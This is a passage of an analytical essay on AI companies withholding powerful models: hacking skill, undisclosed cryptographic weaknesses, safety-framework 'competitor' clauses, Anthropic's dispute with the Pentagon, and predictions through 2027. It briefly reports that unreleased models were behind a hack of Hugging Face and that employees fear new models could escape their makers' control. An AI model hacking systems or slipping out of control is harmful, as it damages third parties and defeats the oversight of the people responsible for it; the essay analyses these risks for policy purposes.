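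This restraint has a good chance of lasting until most important systems have moved to the new standards. By keeping quiet, the companies lose some prestige but few sales, and they depend on the same cryptography as everyone else. Both now plan to adopt the new standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. However, if researchers at two companies could find such weaknesses within months of each other, a third group might do so too. The companies noted that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

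### A model kept inside the company still works

Mills' sources say Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In November, employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

Keeping a model internal does not prevent every kind of harm. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the hacking of Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it could have reacted sooner to prevent that attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

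The largest gap in the comparison with product features is that withholding a dangerous model from release does not prevent all the harm it can do. Because Microsoft did not release VALL-E 2, scammers could not use it to defraud someone's grandparents. But a model that is hard to control can cause harm wherever it runs, and people inside the company can misuse it.

A company also gives up less when it keeps a research model to itself. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a model can similarly speed up AI research, its developer may get the greatest benefit without selling access.

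Keeping a model internal also stops competitors from training on its answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's output to improve Kimi K3. A company may therefore withhold a model for competitive reasons as well as for safety.

### What happens if a rival is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks. Since April 2025, it has included a provision that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

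In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing an earlier promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind with a promise to "delay" development if it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its measures as recommendations "for the industry collectively", because they protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

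The argument for such clauses is that a company achieves little by holding back a capability that is available elsewhere. OpenAI's experience with voice cloning supports this.

But the clauses also give the least careful developer influence over everyone else. Suppose two companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a third releases a similar model with safeguards rated 2. If the rule only requires companies to stay above the rival, the two careful companies could drop to 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether the condition is met. And once a dangerous capability is on the market, each new seller can argue that its own product adds little risk.

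Moonshot's stated aim works in much the same way. It allows the company to release models that are as good at hacking as the best existing open model, so the limit rises whenever any developer releases an open model that exceeds it.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense tested whether an AI company would keep its limits with a customer much more powerful than any police department. Anthropic signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department later insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

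Anthropic refused to give way by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons too.

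Holding back cost Anthropic more than it cost the companies in most of the product cases. IBM, by comparison, gave way when a government offered it contracts. Anthropic objected to AI controlling weapons partly on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough. Its objection to surveillance was more a matter of principle, since Claude can already sort through large amounts of personal data.

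Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Those rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

The two sides have worked together on security despite the dispute. In December, Anthropic was consulting the government closely about the cryptographic weaknesses and urging others to follow the advice of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

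Even so, the Pentagon could get a frontier model from another supplier after Anthropic refused, just as the police could turn to Amazon's competitors.

### Is a delay of months worth having?

The case for delay is stronger for hacking skill than it was for voice cloning, because Anthropic gave the withheld model to people who could fix the flaws it found. Its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. OpenAI's delay of voice cloning gave banks little more than a warning. When Anthropic announced the restriction, Willison (2026) agreed with it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

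Delay is also useful for cryptography, because organisations can replace a weak method completely, whereas new software flaws keep appearing. But if the weaknesses affect encryption, delay won't protect any encrypted messages that someone may already have recorded to read later.

Critics can point out that few defenders benefit. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but by early June it had approved about 200 organisations. It also said that the main bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. A small hospital with an overworked IT department may make little progress in three extra months.

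The same delay can help one organisation much more than another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unrepaired flaw independently gives an attacker a 2% chance of breaking in. An attacker then has an 87% chance of breaking into an organisation with 100 flaws. Repairing 30 of them lowers this only to 76%, while repairing 90 lowers it to 18%. A delay of a few months therefore helps most where people can repair nearly every flaw in that time. Partial repairs may help even less than in this example, because real attackers look for the weakest point.

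Delaying a release also keeps useful tools from honest programmers and scientists, and it concentrates power in the developer and the customers it chooses. These harms are easier to justify when defenders are using the time well and no similar model is openly available.

The two months before Fable 5 were probably useful, although GPT-5.5 reduced their value. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If the companies are right, later delays will achieve less unless repairs speed up.

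### Seven predictions

These predictions extend the record to the end of 2027, except where they give another date. The percentages are rough judgements.

1. An open-weight model will match Mythos Preview's 68.6% on AISI's expert hacking tasks by June 2027, provided AISI keeps testing and publishing (80%). Open models soon offered the voice cloning that larger companies withheld, and AISI's estimated lag points to an earlier date than June. But Chinese developers may cut more hacking skill than Moonshot did, especially since China has proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

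2. Anthropic and OpenAI will both release public models more capable than those they sell now (90%). Anthropic took two months to find a way of selling Mythos-class models, and neither company can easily live without new products. The product cases may mislead here because no voice cloning tool ever threatened to escape its maker's control. If employees are right that the newest models do, better filters for customers won't be enough.

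3. Both companies will still require approval for their least restricted hacking models, but many more customers will have it (85%). OpenAI's custom voices followed this path. A serious attack by an approved customer could reverse it, as could another government order, and voice cloning never faced one.

4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will all still block help with making biological weapons in their public models (95%). OpenAI and Google kept their bans on sexual images of real people even when Grok had enormous success with them. However, hardly any honest customer needs to undress a stranger in a photo, while vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as a weapon-maker. Developers will probably face pressure to narrow what they block.

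5. At least one of the three will weaken a written safety commitment without clearly mentioning it in its summary of the changes (85%). Amazon narrowed its police moratorium this way, and Zhu found the same pattern in safety frameworks. California's new fines may make companies more careful about how they describe changes, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who could sue over a misleading account.

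6. OpenAI will not publicly invoke its competitor clause (85%). It did not mention competition when it allowed edits to photos of faces soon after Stable Diffusion's release. The clause is different because it requires a public announcement, but OpenAI can avoid that by citing another reason or rewriting the framework.

7. Someone will publish enough detail about at least one of the withheld cryptographic weaknesses for outside experts to confirm it (60%). Other groups copied GPT-2 within months, and knowing that a weakness exists tells researchers where effort may pay off. Cryptographers may be more cautious than the people who copied GPT-2, though, and an intelligence agency that found the same weakness would have every reason to keep it secret.
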